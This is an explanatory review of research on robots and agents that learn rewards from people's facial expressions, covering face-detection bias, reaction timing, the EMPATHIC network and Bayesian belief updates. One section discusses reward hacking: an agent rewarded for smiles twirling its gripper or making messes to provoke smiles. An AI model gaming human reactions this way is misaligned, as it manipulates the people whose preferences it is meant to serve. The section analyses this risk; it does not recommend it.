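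### Skin tone, gender and age

A program that fails to find a face can't measure any AUs. Mittal, Thakral and colleagues (2022), in *Are Face Detection Models Biased?*, tested four face detectors on images they had collected and labelled by hand, and found large differences in accuracy by gender and skin tone. Other properties of the images also affected accuracy, so the differences may not be due to demographics alone. If a robot's detector has the same weakness, the robot will learn more slowly from some people than from others because it detects fewer of their reactions.

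The evidence on how well programs measure a face after finding it is more reassuring, but narrow. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (2021) reports a test of OpenFace on 24,600 images in which experts had coded the AUs. OpenFace's accuracy did not differ significantly between men and women for AU12 or AU6 (the cheek raiser, which often accompanies a smile). However, each person's gender was guessed by another program, which was 94.5% accurate, and the test did not cover skin tone or the AUs involved in frowning.

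Age can change what an action unit looks like, for example through wrinkles (*Uncovering the Bias in Facial Expressions*, 2020). Subtracting the median, as OpenFace does, should remove permanent lines, but older skin may also fold differently when the face moves. The EMPATHIC recordings can't show whether this matters, since the oldest participant was 28.

### Brief and weak expressions

Many spontaneous reactions are much smaller than the expressions people make on purpose. Cui and colleagues warn that software often misses micro-expressions, slight movements that last less than half a second, because common training sets contain only acted or exaggerated expressions.

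A weak expression may also be no larger than the measurement error. On DISFA, the AU4 scores from Feng and colleagues' network differed from the expert's by an average of 0.50 on the 0-to-5 scale. That error hardly matters for a scowl of intensity 4, but it is half the size of a slight frown of intensity 1.

Brief expressions are harder to distinguish from errors. At 30 frames a second, a movement lasting a fifth of a second appears in only six frames, and a false reading can look much the same. Max pooling preserves both. If a unit had a falsely high score in 2% of frames, and these errors were independent, 18% of ten-frame groups would contain at least one error.

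Smoothing the scores over time removes many false readings, but it also flattens brief expressions. For the REACT recordings, Candon and colleagues took a weighted average over 30 frames, which would reduce a six-frame expression with an intensity of 2 to a peak of about 0.5. Feng and colleagues averaged over only three frames, which preserves brief expressions much better but removes less noise.

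The problem may get worse the longer someone uses a robot. In REACT-Shutter, the total of the participants' AU scores fell slightly over the session, though much of the variation had other causes. In REACT-Nao, people reacted less to the robot's third visit to their side of the screen in the fourth game than to its first visit in the third game, although the robot was following the same strategy. A robot that learns over months in someone's home may have to rely on weaker expressions than any in these recordings.

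## Where the meaning of an expression comes from

OpenFace may report that an observer raised the corners of her mouth to an intensity of 2, but a robot can't infer from this number whether it did well. Cui and colleagues point out that a smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. Researchers have linked expressions to reward values in three ways: with a coding scheme written in advance, with feedback that people give on purpose, and with the known rewards of a training task.

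### A fixed code

The simplest method is to treat smiles as rewards and frowns as punishments. Broekens (2007), in *Affect and Learning*, tried this on a simulated robot that learned a task while a person watched. Software classified the person's expressions as positive or negative and passed the result to the robot as an extra reward, in addition to those from its environment. The robot learned faster with the extra reward than without it. According to Li and colleagues, each expression had a fixed value, and nine stickers on the person's face helped the software recognise expressions. Because the environment's rewards already defined the task, the experiment doesn't show that the robot could have learned it from smiles and frowns alone.

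Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, used a similar code for a small wheeled robot that learned its way through a maze. A happy face counted as +1, while anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness all counted as -1. For each action a in state s, the robot estimated Q, the long-term reward it expected from the maze, and H, the feedback it expected from the person. It then chose the action with the highest value of

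α_q Q(s, a) + α_h H(s, a).

Both weights start at 1, but α_h is multiplied by 0.9999 at every step, so it falls to about 0.37 after 10,000 steps and eventually approaches zero. The person's face therefore guides early exploration, but the maze's rewards determine the robot's final behaviour. A bad code would be more likely to delay learning than to mislead the robot permanently.

The expression-recognition software got the sign of the feedback wrong about 15% of the time, yet Arakawa and colleagues report that the robot learned well. If such errors are random, the feedback for a good action averages 0.85 - 0.15 = 0.70 instead of 1, which is still positive. Errors in the rule that assigns a value to each expression don't average out. If someone frowns when she concentrates, every frown counts as -1 no matter how accurately the software detects it.

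Arakawa and colleagues used real faces only in this demonstration, which they documented in a video. In their main experiments, on two simple simulated games, a program replaced the person and gave +1 whenever the agent moved closer to its goal. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a review of the field, questions how well such artificial feedback represents what real people do. In the simulations, adding the feedback directly to the environment's reward, as Broekens had done, helped when the feedback was immediate but not when it arrived a step or two late, a weakness that also matters for faces.

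Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019), in *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, used drivers' own facial expressions instead of an observer's. They recorded five people's faces while each drove a simulated vehicle around a maze for an average of 11 minutes. A neural network then learned to predict from the view ahead how likely the driver was to smile. A second network, trained to imitate a human driver, gave a probability for each of five steering angles. To steer, the vehicle added six times the predicted likelihood of a smile to each probability and chose the angle with the highest total.

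With the predicted smiles, the vehicle drove for an average of 80 seconds before hitting something, compared with 53 seconds for imitation alone, and covered 46% more ground. A version that used predicted fight-or-flight responses instead lasted longer, 88 seconds, but covered less ground than the smile version. These results are encouraging for exploration, but they don't establish that smiles caused the improvement. Zadok and colleagues chose the weight of six by testing how well the vehicle explored with several values, while plain imitation had no such weight to adjust. They also didn't test meaningless smile scores, so any signal that distinguished open space from walls might have worked as well.

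A fixed code needs no training data that links faces to rewards, so a robot can use it with a stranger straight away. But the designer has to assume that everyone smiles and frowns for the same reasons, and the robot can't discover that a particular person doesn't.

### Explicit feedback as the teacher

A person can give her expressions her own meanings if the robot learns which ones tend to come before her explicit feedback. Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016), in *Face valuing*, tested this on a simulated task in which an agent picks a grip and moves towards an object, as a prosthetic hand might. If the user disliked what the agent was doing, she pressed a button, which gave the agent a reward of -5 and sent it back to the start. All other steps earned 0. The agent observed only the positions of 23 points on the user's eyebrows and mouth, not the object or the grip.

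The agent used an algorithm called Sarsa(λ) to learn a value function, q(x, a), which estimates the total future reward if the agent takes action a when the user's face looks like x. In the algorithm's standard linear form, q(x, a) = wᵀφ(x, a), where φ is a list of features describing the face and the action, and w is a list of weights. After each step, the agent calculates the temporal-difference error, which is how much better or worse things look than it had expected:

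δ = r + q(x′, a′) - q(x, a)

Here r is the reward it just received, and x′ and a′ are the next face and the next action. There is no discount factor because the task is undiscounted. The agent then updates its weights:

e ← λe + φ(x, a)

w ← w + βδe

The step size, β, controls how fast the agent learns. The list e is a fading record of recent features, so a button press also changes the values of faces and actions from a few steps earlier.

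Suppose all values start at 0, β is 0.1, each combination of face and action has a single feature, and λ is 0. The user scowls, the agent moves forward, and she presses the button. The error is -5, so the value of moving forward at a scowl drops to -0.5. Later the agent moves forward at a slight frown, the frown deepens into a scowl, and the agent chooses to move forward again. The error for the first of these two moves is 0 + (-0.5) - 0 = -0.5, so the value of moving forward at a slight frown drops to -0.05 before she has pressed the button again. In this way the agent learns to recognise disapproval earlier and earlier.

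In the hardest version of the task, the agent had five grips and was given a new object in each of 15 episodes. The user pressed the button 137 times on average with the agent that read her face, and 624 times with one that received the identity of the object and grip instead. The face-reading agent had learned to go through the grips until her expression indicated that it should go ahead.

Part of this gap comes from the design of the test. The other agent had never encountered any of the objects before, so nothing it learned about one object helped with the next. In the simplest settings, with only two grips, it did better than the face-reading agent. The test also used a single trained user for all the runs. She didn't know which agent she was working with, but Veeriah and colleagues had told her to use simple, repeatable expressions, so her expressions were explicit feedback, like button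 presses.

Face valuing assumes only that the user uses expressions consistently, so someone could teach the agent to go ahead whenever she raised an eyebrow. But if her expressions fade as she gets used to the agent, it may keep changing grips because the sign of approval no longer comes.

### Predicting keypresses in Infinite Mario

Li and colleagues had far more data than Veeriah and colleagues. The agent Li and colleagues used was based on TAMER, a framework that Brad Knox and Peter Stone developed for learning from human feedback without any reward from the environment. A TAMER agent learns a function R̂_H(s, a) that predicts the person's feedback for action a in state s. In the original version, it chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback.

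People take time to respond, so TAMER divides each keypress among the agent's recent actions according to how likely each was to have caused it. An action with a 60% chance of having caused a +1 keypress gets 0.6. The total for an action is its label, h, and a simple linear version of TAMER updates its weights by

w ← w + β(h - R̂_H(s, a))Φ(s, a),

where Φ is a list of features describing the state and the action. If the agent predicted 0.2 for this action and the label is 0.6, the update raises the prediction.

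Only keypresses trained the agent in the museum study, but Li and colleagues told some visitors to train it with their faces as well. Some visitors also saw a leaderboard comparing their agent with those of relatives or friends in the same room. Li and colleagues excluded some visitors for reasons such as misunderstanding the instructions, which left 498. They also dropped 31 participants from the facial analysis because of problems such as covered faces, talking and chewing gum.

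They then trained a neural network to predict whether a keypress was positive or negative from the two seconds of video around it. The data included about 207,000 keypresses, and they tested the network only on people whose faces were not in the training data. Random guesses were right about 50% of the time.

| Group | People after exclusions | Keypresses predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 109 | 66% |
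| Told to use their faces too | 100 | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 135 | 73% |
| Told to use their faces, with leaderboard | 154 | 78% |

The first group's reactions were probably the most natural, and the network misjudged a third of them. The leaderboard improved accuracy more than the instruction to use facial expressions did, which suggests that faces are easier to interpret when people care about the result. This fits the reasoning behind tying pay to the score in EMPATHIC.

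Li and colleagues then replaced every keypress in the recordings with the network's prediction and trained new agents on the result. In the first three groups, these agents did only slightly better than agents trained on random feedback. In the fourth, their score reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 for agents that always received the correct sign. Finishing a level is worth 100 points, so even the better agents probably failed to finish the first level in most games.

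Live learning would be harder because the network would also have to determine whether an expression had anything to do with the agent. Here it was given the time of each keypress and only had to predict its sign. On the other hand, a live agent could try its own moves and learn from the person's reactions, while the new agents had only recordings of an earlier agent's moves.

Agents trained on the original keypresses, divided among actions as TAMER prescribes, eventually recovered from a drop in performance partway through training, but agents given only the correct sign of the feedback did not. Li and colleagues therefore suggest predicting the amount of feedback as well as its sign.

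The network learns only what faces look like around a keypress, and someone watching without pressing a key may look different. Earlier TAMER studies found that people give a lot of feedback at first and very little later, so people who stop pressing keys may still have an opinion of what the agent is doing.

### Known payoffs

EMPATHIC takes its labels from the training game's rewards rather than from keypresses, which works only if the observers want the agent to earn those rewards. Cui and colleagues believe their system was the first to try to learn from people who had not been told to teach or react.

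A keypress marks a moment when the observer had an opinion, whereas a game's rewards also label events that the observer missed or didn't care about. Training on these extra events makes the data noisier, but it also teaches the network how often people show no reaction when something goes wrong, which it could not learn from video around keypresses alone.

The labels are also tied to the reward scale of the training game. An event in a kitchen may not produce the same expression as a $6 gain in Robotaxi. For can sorting, Cui and colleagues kept only the distinction between positive and negative. The kind of event may matter as well as its value. Someone who laughs when a cartoon bus costs her $5 may look horrified when a robot breaks a $5 glass. Cui and colleagues expect a single mapping to be useful for many people and tasks, but expect one trained for a particular person or task to work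 better.

### Reaction as reward, reaction as evidence

Once an agent can assign a value v(x) to a reaction x, it can treat that value as its reward. It then looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

v(x₀) + γv(x₁) + γ²v(x₂) + …

Alternatively, it can try to maximise the return under the observer's hidden reward function, Rᴴ, and use her reactions only as evidence about Rᴴ.

The difference between treating smiles as reward and treating them as evidence matters when something other than good work makes people smile. Suppose an observer smiles 30% of the time when a robot arm sorts a can and 80% of the time when it twirls its gripper. An arm that earns a point per smile does best by twirling its gripper instead of sorting. An arm that treats smiles as evidence gains nothing from the smiles themselves, and it has a reason to keep sorting after the observer leaves.

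An experiment by Knox and colleagues, which Li and colleagues describe, shows that getting a reaction can conflict with doing the task well. The researchers programmed an agent to behave worse whenever its trainer gave feedback less often. The agent received more feedback but performed worse. It did not learn this behaviour itself, and the trainer gave feedback by pressing keys. But an agent rewarded for smiles could learn something similar, such as making a mess so that people smile when it cleans up.

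Most of the earlier systems treat reactions as rewards, although their designs limit the harm this can do. Broekens, and Arakawa and colleagues, combined reactions with the task's own rewards, and in DQN-TAMER the weight of the person's feedback decreases over time. Zadok and colleagues' vehicle can't elicit real smiles because nobody is watching it. A TAMER agent chooses actions to maximise the feedback it predicts, but Li and colleagues set its discount factor to 0, so it counted only the immediate response and gained nothing by setting up a later smile. A later version of TAMER, with a discount factor close to 1, maximises total predicted feedback over time.

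In face valuing, by contrast, only the button counts as a reward. The agent uses the user's face to predict whether she will press it. If the wrong grip amuses her but she still presses the button, the agent gets -5.

Treating reactions as rewards makes sense when the robot's goal is to produce them. Li and colleagues mention robots that use the audience's laughter and smiles to learn to tell jokes. Researchers also still use the approach for other tasks, as in the 2025 work on brain signals.

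In Robotaxi, EMPATHIC uses reactions as evidence about which of six possible reward rankings is correct. The agent keeps a belief about the rankings and drives as well as it can for the most likely one. It has no incentive to produce smiles, because none of the rankings gives a reward for them and the agent doesn't plan its moves to provoke them. It can still draw the wrong conclusion from a smile.

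Suppose the robot arm starts with a 50% belief that the observer wants it to twirl its gripper, and its model assumes that people smile at 60% of the things they want and 10% of the things they don't. One smile raises the belief to 86%, and a second, independent smile raises it to 97%, so the arm keeps twirling whether or not the observer wants it to. If the model accounted for people smiling at 55% of the twirls they don't want, the first smile would have raised the belief only to 52%.

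The protection therefore depends on how well the robot's model accounts for other reasons to smile. EMPATHIC's reaction mapping can't learn that twirls are funny because its input contains no information about the task. The short list of candidates limits the damage in Robotaxi, where the worst outcome is a bus that chases the wrong kind of object. EMPATHIC also lets a developer skip the belief and use the estimated rewards to improve the agent's policy directly, which would bring back the incentive to produce smiles.

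## Mapping a reaction to a reward value

EMPATHIC's reaction mapping can estimate rewards only if people's reactions contain information about those rewards. Cui and colleagues checked this before designing the network by personally trying to estimate rewards from the reactions.

### The human proxy test

Each of the six authors watched one shortened Robotaxi episode from each of the 17 participants, with a synchronised video of the participant's face next to the game. Colour masks hid what the objects were, so a viewer could see the colour of each object the bus (now a dark green circle) reached, but not whether it was a passenger or a parked car. The background showed the colour of the last object the bus had reached. After each episode, the viewer ranked the three types of object by reward.

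| Viewer | Average τ over 17 episodes | Share of pairs in the right order | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.569 | 78% | 0.004 |
| B | 0.294 | 65% | 0.059 |
| C | 0.255 | 63% | 0.123 |
| D | 0.216 | 61% | 0.185 |
| E | 0.098 | 55% | 0.319 |
| F | -0.176 | 41% | 0.179 |
| Average | 0.209 | 60% | 0.078 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the viewer were guessing. If all six viewers were guessing, the chance that at least one would get a p-value below 0.05 is about 26%. Cui and colleagues therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. This lowered the threshold to 0.0083, and only viewer A's p-value was below it.

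Viewer A's success alone shows that the recordings contain useful information, since A had no other way to work out the rewards. But the other five couldn't reliably extract it, and one did worse than guessing. They had some advantages over an ordinary viewer, because they had designed the game and knew that one type of object was good and two were bad. None of them had trained for the test, though, and practice might have helped.

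The viewers could also see how the bus moved, so if an observer winced as it turned towards an object, the viewers could connect the wince with that object before the bus reached it. The reaction mapping lacks this context. In *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, Candon (2026) adds information about the social context to people's nonverbal signals and reports more accurate predictions of their preferences.

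Human viewers found some observers harder to interpret than others. When Cui and colleagues later ran their trained mapping on the same episodes, it generally did badly on the hard-to-interpret observers and well on the easy ones.

### Seven gestures

The viewers identified seven gestures that had helped them: smiling, pouting, raising the eyebrows, frowning, nodding, shaking the head and rolling the eyes. Two of them then marked when each gesture started and stopped in the recordings, and whether it looked positive, negative or neutral. They couldn't see the game while doing this, so knowing about a crash couldn't influence how they interpreted a face. They didn't measure how well they agreed, because they planned to use the annotations as an aid to training and not as the correct answers.

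Cui and colleagues then counted how often each kind of reward occurred in the seconds around the start of each gesture. Frowns tended to occur with negative events and nods with positive ones. Smiles made up a large share of the gestures but were not strongly associated with either.

The result for smiles counts against fixed codes. For example, the maze robot of Arakawa and colleagues counted every happy face as +1, a rule that would have added mostly noise in Robotaxi. Cui and colleagues accept that the finding may be specific to their game or their participants, though it agrees with earlier psychological research on smiles.

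The counts for roadblocks (-1) and parked cars (-5) had very similar shapes for most gestures. No single gesture distinguished the two losses, though an observer may well react differently to losing $1 and losing $5. This limits how accurately a mapping can rank the objects. A mapping that always identified passengers but ranked the other two objects at random would get the full ranking right half the time and average a τ of 2/3. Such mistakes matter little in Robotaxi, but they would matter more for a household robot that had to choose between being slow and breaking a plate.

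### When reactions happen

The mapping also depends on matching each event to the right part of the video. Gestures such as frowns and nods most often began about 1.47 seconds after an event, so a system that analysed the observer's face only at the moment of a crash would usually miss the frown.

Across all the gestures, reactions were likely to begin anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it. Some of the early reactions are probably anticipation, but others may be late reactions to the previous event, since the bus often reaches one object soon after another.

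Cui and colleagues used this range to limit their search for the best window of video. The network takes in pooled frames, each of which combines several consecutive video frames. To estimate the reward at pooled frame T, it receives every pooled frame from T - k to T + ℓ. They considered only values of k that reached back at most 2.8 seconds and values of ℓ that reached forward at most 3.6 seconds.

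The best settings found were k = 0 and ℓ = 12, so the window starts at the event and includes the 12 pooled frames after it. These 12 frames had to fit into 3.6 seconds, so each covers at most about 0.3 seconds, or nine frames of video.

The chosen window leaves out almost all anticipation, but early reactions may still be useful. Each extra pooled frame adds 89 numbers to the input, which makes a network harder to train on so few recordings. The input also includes a little information from before the event, because the head-motion features in each frame summarise the previous 50 feature frames.

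A window that extends past the event has two drawbacks. The robot has to wait for the last frame, up to 3.6 seconds after the event, before it can estimate the reward. The window may also contain a reaction to something else. If the bus hits a parked car and picks up a passenger two seconds later, the observer's relieved nod becomes part of a training example labelled -5.

### The network

The 13 pooled frames in a window contain 13 × 35 = 455 action-unit values and 13 × 54 = 702 head-motion values. The network puts each set in a single list where every value has a fixed position, so it can weight a lowered brow differently in the third frame than in the tenth.

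Two separate linear layers, or encoders, first condense the lists. Each output is a weighted sum of all the values in one list. The program joins these outputs and passes them to a multilayer perceptron, a standard network in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer.

| Part of the network | Numbers in | Numbers out |
|---|---|---|
| Action-unit encoder | 455 | 64 |
| Head-motion encoder | 702 | 32 |
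| Hidden layer 1 | 96 | 128 |
| Hidden layer 2 | 128 | 128 |
| Hidden layer 3 | 128 | 64 |
| Hidden layer 4 | 64 | 8 |
| Reward output | 8 | 3 |
| Gesture output, for training | 128 | 130 |

After each hidden layer, the network rescales the values to a common range and shrinks any negative ones to 1% of their size. The shrinking matters because a stack of linear layers can do no more than a single one. It lets the network learn combinations, for example that lowered eyebrows mean something different during a nod than during a shake of the head.

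The three final numbers are scores for the reward classes +6, -1 and -5. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the three results, so the probabilities add up to 1.

The mapping has no class for "nothing happened". Cui and colleagues trained it only on windows that began with a reward, so it divides its probability among +6, -1 and -5 even when the observer is looking at an empty stretch of road. In Robotaxi, the program can detect when the bus has reached an object and ignore the mapping at other times. A robot in a kitchen would need some other way to identify which moments count as events.

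The network has about 107,000 adjustable weights, of which about 17,000 belong to the gesture output. The 51 recorded episodes contain only 10,200 time steps, many of them without any reward. A network this size could easily memorise its training examples instead of learning how reactions relate to reward. To prevent this, the program uses dropout, which sets randomly chosen values in the hidden layers to zero at each training step so that the network can't rely on any one of them. The dropout rate is high, at 63%.

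### The loss function

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For one training example, the loss is

L = -y · log(softmax(z)) - λ₁ y_bin · log(softmax(z_bin)) + λ₂ ‖a - o‖₂.

The list z holds the network's scores for the three reward classes, and y has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for the other two. The term -y · log(softmax(z)) is therefore minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. It is 0 if that probability was 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

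**Sign of the reward.** The reward-class term treats +6, -1 and -5 as three unrelated labels, so it doesn't account for mistaking a crash for a passenger being worse than mistaking one kind of crash for another. The term with y_bin and z_bin adds this distinction by merging the two penalties into one negative class and checking only whether the predicted sign is correct.

Suppose two networks classify the reward for a crash into a parked car, where the correct class is -5. The first gives probabilities of 0.2 to +6, 0.5 to -1 and 0.3 to -5, while the second gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The reward-class term is 1.20 for both, since each gives 0.3 to the correct class. If the program adds up the probabilities of the two penalties, the first network gives 0.8 to the correct sign and the second only 0.5. The best setting found in the search, λ₁ = 2, doubles the sign term, which therefore adds 0.45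 to the first network's loss and 1.39 to the second's, for totals of 1.65 and 2.59.

The extra weight on the sign suits the data, since the annotators' gestures also separated good events from bad ones better than they separated the two penalties. But it only partly restores the order of the rewards, because if the bus picks up a passenger, the sign term is the same whether the network predicted a roadblock or a parked car.

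**Gestures.** The network also has to predict the annotators' labels. The list a contains ten yes-or-no labels for each of the 13 pooled frames, a number that matches the seven gestures plus the three sentiments (positive, negative and neutral). The list o contains the network's 130 predictions. The distance between the two lists, ‖a - o‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If the network were completely wrong about four labels and right about all the others, the distance would be 2. The search set λ₂ to 1.

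A crash supplies one reward label, but the gesture annotations of the same few seconds supply 130 more, which gives the network much more to learn from. These annotations train the shared layers to recognise gestures such as nods and frowns, which people had already found useful. The trained mapping doesn't need annotations, so nobody has to mark up the video of a new observer.

Adding the gesture term produced the lowest test loss, but the mapping still ranked rewards better than chance without it. Cui, Zhang and colleagues therefore call the term optional in *Demonstration of the EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. Leaving it out saves many hours of annotation and avoids teaching the network two researchers' opinions of which expressions look positive, which might not suit observers from another culture.

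### Splitting the recordings and choosing the settings

Cui and colleagues had only three episodes from each of the 17 participants. They set aside one randomly chosen episode per participant for the final evaluation, which left 34 episodes for training the network and choosing its settings.

They then split these 34 episodes in 17 different ways, once for each participant. In each split, one of that participant's two episodes was the validation set. Half an episode from every participant went into the test set, 8.5 episodes in all, and the remaining 24.5 formed the training set. After each pass through the training data, they measured the network's loss on the test set. They kept the version with the lowest loss and ran it on the validation episode. Most researchers use the words "test" and "validation" the other way round.

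Cui and colleagues chose the settings by random search, which tries random combinations and keeps the best. The search covered the window size, the learning rate, the dropout rate, λ₁ and λ₂, and the number and size of the hidden layers. They evaluated each combination on all 17 divisions of the data.

The paper is inconsistent about how the winning combination was chosen. In one passage, the criterion is average loss on the validation episodes, and in another it is average loss on the test sets. Selecting on the test sets is more lenient, because the program had already used them to decide when to stop training. Neither method used the 17 episodes set aside for the final evaluation.

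Every participant in the final evaluation also appears in the training data. The evaluation therefore tests how well the mapping interprets new reactions from people whose reactions it was trained on, but not how well it would work for a stranger, whose frown may be weaker or mean something else.

Cui and colleagues also ran an ablation study to see how much each part of the network contributes, comparing the full network with three reduced versions: one without the gesture term, one that received only action units and one that received only head motion. They ran a separate random search for each version, so none had to use settings chosen for another. The full network had the lowest average loss on the test and validation sets, and its validation loss varied least from person to person.

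They didn't try removing the sign term, so its contribution is unknown. The comparison also measured only the loss. A network can lower its loss by becoming more confident about events it already classifies correctly, which may not improve its ranking of rewards.

### Why raw video failed

The network that Cui and colleagues tried to train directly on the video had two parts. A convolutional network called ResNet-18 turned each image into a list of features, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM) processed these lists in order, keeping a running summary. In principle, such a network could learn to detect signs that action units don't capture, such as the eye-rolling that had helped the human viewers.

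Its loss never fell below that of a program that ignores the video and always assigns each reward class a probability equal to its overall frequency. If the three classes were equally common, that program would have a reward-class loss of ln 3, or about 1.10.

Cui and colleagues suspect that the main problem was tuning, because the network was too large for an extensive random search and they had to adjust its settings by hand. They add that they may also have had too little data. Tuning seems the more likely explanation. A large network with too little data usually memorises its training examples, so its training loss falls even though it does badly on new examples, but here the training loss stayed high. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a better-tuned network could learn from raw video.

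### Predicting more than the reward

A mapping trained to predict rewards learns nothing from most of the bus's moves, including sudden turns away from a passenger that may make an observer frown. Cui and colleagues therefore tried to predict six other quantities that provide a label for every move.

All six depend on the value of a state, V, which is the expected total discounted reward from that state on. V* is the value if the bus drives as well as possible from there, and Vᵇ is the value if it drives erratically, as it actually does. The Q-value of a move is its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to.

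| Target | Definition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Q* | Q-value if the bus drives as well as possible afterwards | How good the prospects are at best |
| Qᵇ | Q-value if the bus goes on driving as it does | How good the prospects really are |
| Optimality | 1 if the move has the highest Q*, otherwise 0 | Whether the move was the best available |
| Advantage under the best policy | Q* - V* | How much the move loses compared with the best one |
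| Advantage under the actual policy | Qᵇ - Vᵇ | Whether the move was better or worse than the bus's average |
| Surprise | Qᵇ - Q* | The gap between the real prospects and the best ones |

These labels would have been very useful. An optimality label immediately marks a turn away from a passenger as a mistake, so a robot that could infer the label from the observer's face would not have to wait for a crash to learn of the mistake.

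None of the six worked. As soon as the training loss began to fall, the test and validation losses began to rise, because the networks were memorising their training examples. On new data, they never did better than a program that always predicts the average label.

Cui and colleagues blame what they call time-aliasing, in which consecutive steps have almost the same input but different labels. If the bus turns away from a passenger and turns back on the next step, the optimality label is 0 for the first move and 1 for the second. But the observer's face changes more slowly than that, and the windows for the two moves overlap. If a time step lasted as long as two pooled frames, the windows would share 11 of their 13 frames. The network could then fit both labels only by memorising tiny differences between nearly identical inputs.

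Rewards cause less trouble because they often have steps with no reward between them, and the mapping doesn't train on those steps. So the windows it trains on are usually further apart and look less alike.

Time-aliasing explains the failure on optimality and advantage better than the failure on Q-values, which mostly change gradually. If the bus drives straight to a passenger three steps away, and everything after the pickup is ignored, the Q-values of the three moves are about 5.4, 5.7 and 6 with a discount factor of 0.95. Neighbouring moves here have similar labels as well as similar inputs. Q-values may instead be hard to predict because people react to changes in their prospects rather than to how good those prospects are overall. For example, an observer who has been doing well for a while may stop smiling even though the Q-values are still high.

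The labels were also imperfect because Cui and colleagues calculated them as if the game never ended, although it stops after 200 steps. They suggest this as another possible cause, but it probably matters only near the end of an episode, since a reward 60 steps away counts for less than 5% of its full value.

### Tasks without separate events

Time-aliasing is a serious problem for many ordinary tasks. A robot that wipes a table or folds a shirt does slightly better or worse from one moment to the next, with no distinct event like picking up a passenger. A developer could label every moment and have the same problem as Cui and colleagues, or label only the finished result and lose most of the observer's reactions.

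One alternative is to make the robot's performance change more slowly than the person's response. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) did this with brain signals instead of faces. The 25 participants wore a headband that uses infrared light to track blood flow in the front of the brain. In some sessions they watched an agent land a spacecraft, fly a bird between pipes or move a block with a robot arm. The agent performed well at the start of each episode. It could start failing at a random point, and then it kept failing until the episode ended.

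All the moves after this point were labelled as bad performance, so neighbouring windows nearly always had the same label. This also suits the signal, because blood flow takes five to seven seconds to respond. For people watching the robot arm, a network distinguished good from bad performance with an F1 score of 72 out of 100, where guessing would score 50. Other models predicted a continuous measure of error, based on how far each move was from the choices of ten near-optimal policies. They explained about 77% of its variation when people were watching.

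These results are for people whose data also helped train the models. For new people watching the robot arm, the F1 score fell to 54, and the models of continuous error failed. When Santaniello and colleagues added a fifth of a new person's data to the training, the score rose only to 57.

Overlap between windows may also partly explain the good results for familiar people. Each window lasted about five to seven seconds and started one or two seconds after the previous one, so consecutive windows shared at least 60% of their data. If neighbouring windows were split between the training and test sets, a model could do well by recognising moments it had already encountered. A robot in someone's home also won't always keep failing once it has started; it may drop a sock, pick it up and carry on.

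Another option is to ask people what they thought of each action. Zhang, Narcomey and colleagues (2023) did this with Shutter, the tabletop robot photographer, in *Self-Annotation Methods for Aligning Implicit and Explicit Human Feedback in Human-Robot Interaction*. Before each photograph, Shutter took four actions, such as centring the person's face, telling a joke or deliberately looking away. The 40 participants later watched a video of themselves with the robot and rated every action from 1 to 7 for photographic skill, social appropriateness and entertainment value.

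A neural network then predicted each rating from OpenFace's measurements during the action. It received both the lowest and highest values of each feature in a group of frames, so it could distinguish a brief frown from a lasting one, which EMPATHIC's network could not do.

Zhang and colleagues tested the network only on people who were not in its training data. Its predictions of the skill rating were off by an average of 1.16 points, significantly less than if it had always predicted the average rating. For social appropriateness and entertainment value, it did not do significantly better than always predicting the average. So even with a label for every action from the person reacting, the reactions added useful information about only one of the three qualities.

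The ratings themselves seem sound. Their sum over the actions before a photograph correlated at 0.63 to 0.68 with the participant's overall rating of how the robot had taken it, roughly as expected if each rating worked like a reward. They were also fairly quick to collect, taking less than five minutes for a set of three photographs when participants rated all three qualities of one action before going on to the next.

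But someone has to provide these ratings before the robot can learn from faces alone, and the method needs a clear start and end for each action. Shutter's actions were designed to be separate. Zhang and colleagues point out that other robot tasks may not divide as clearly and may need a finer match between reactions and ratings, which makes time-aliasing a problem again.

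## From single reactions to a belief about the reward function

One reaction is weak evidence of what an observer wants, because people may smile at a crash or show nothing. EMPATHIC therefore combines the reaction mapping's estimates from every event in an episode. In Robotaxi, the program receives the type of each object the bus reaches and infers which of the six candidate reward functions is right, that is, which type is worth +6, which -1 and which -5.

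### Updating the belief

The program starts with a prior, its probability for each candidate before any reactions come in. Cui and colleagues normally gave all six candidates the same prior probability. After each event, the program multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability that the mapping gives to the reward that candidate assigns to the object. It then normalises the results by dividing each by their total, so that they add up to 1.

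In this example with invented numbers, the types of object are A, B and C. The bus reaches an A, and the mapping uses the observer's reaction to assign probabilities of 0.60 to +6, 0.25 to -1 and 0.15 to -5. The bus then reaches a B, and the three probabilities are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50.

| Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C | At the start | After reaching A | After reaching B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
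| +6 | -1 | -5 | 0.167 | 0.300 | 0.25 |
| +6 | -5 | -1 | 0.167 | 0.300 | 0.41 |
| -1 | +6 | -5 | 0.167 | 0.125 | 0.07 |
| -1 | -5 | +6 | 0.167 | 0.125 | 0.17 |
| -5 | +6 | -1 | 0.167 | 0.075 | 0.04 |
| -5 | -1 | +6 | 0.167 | 0.075 | 0.06 |

The candidate with the highest final probability assigns +6 to A and -5 to B. Its probability is 0.30 after the first event. The second event multiplies this by 0.50 to give 0.15. The six products add up to 0.365, so the normalised probability is 0.15 / 0.365, or 0.41.

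The bus has not reached a C yet, but the program's probability that C is the valuable type has dropped from 0.33 to 0.23, because A now seems more likely to be worth +6.

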